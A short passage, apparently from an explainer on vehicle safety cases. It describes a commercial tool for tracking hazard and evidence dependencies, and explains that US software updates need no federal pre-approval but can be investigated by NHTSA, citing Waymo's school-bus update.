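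Software can help track the dependencies. Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian* describes a commercial tool that links hazards, design changes and evidence, and can generate safety documents. The announcement contains no test of how well the tool works. If an AI tool drafts the argument, a person who knows the system still has to check whether the linked evidence supports the claim.

In the United States, an update needs no federal approval in advance, so the company decides whether its evidence is still good enough. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it did with Waymo's school-bus update, and require a recall if it finds a safety defect.
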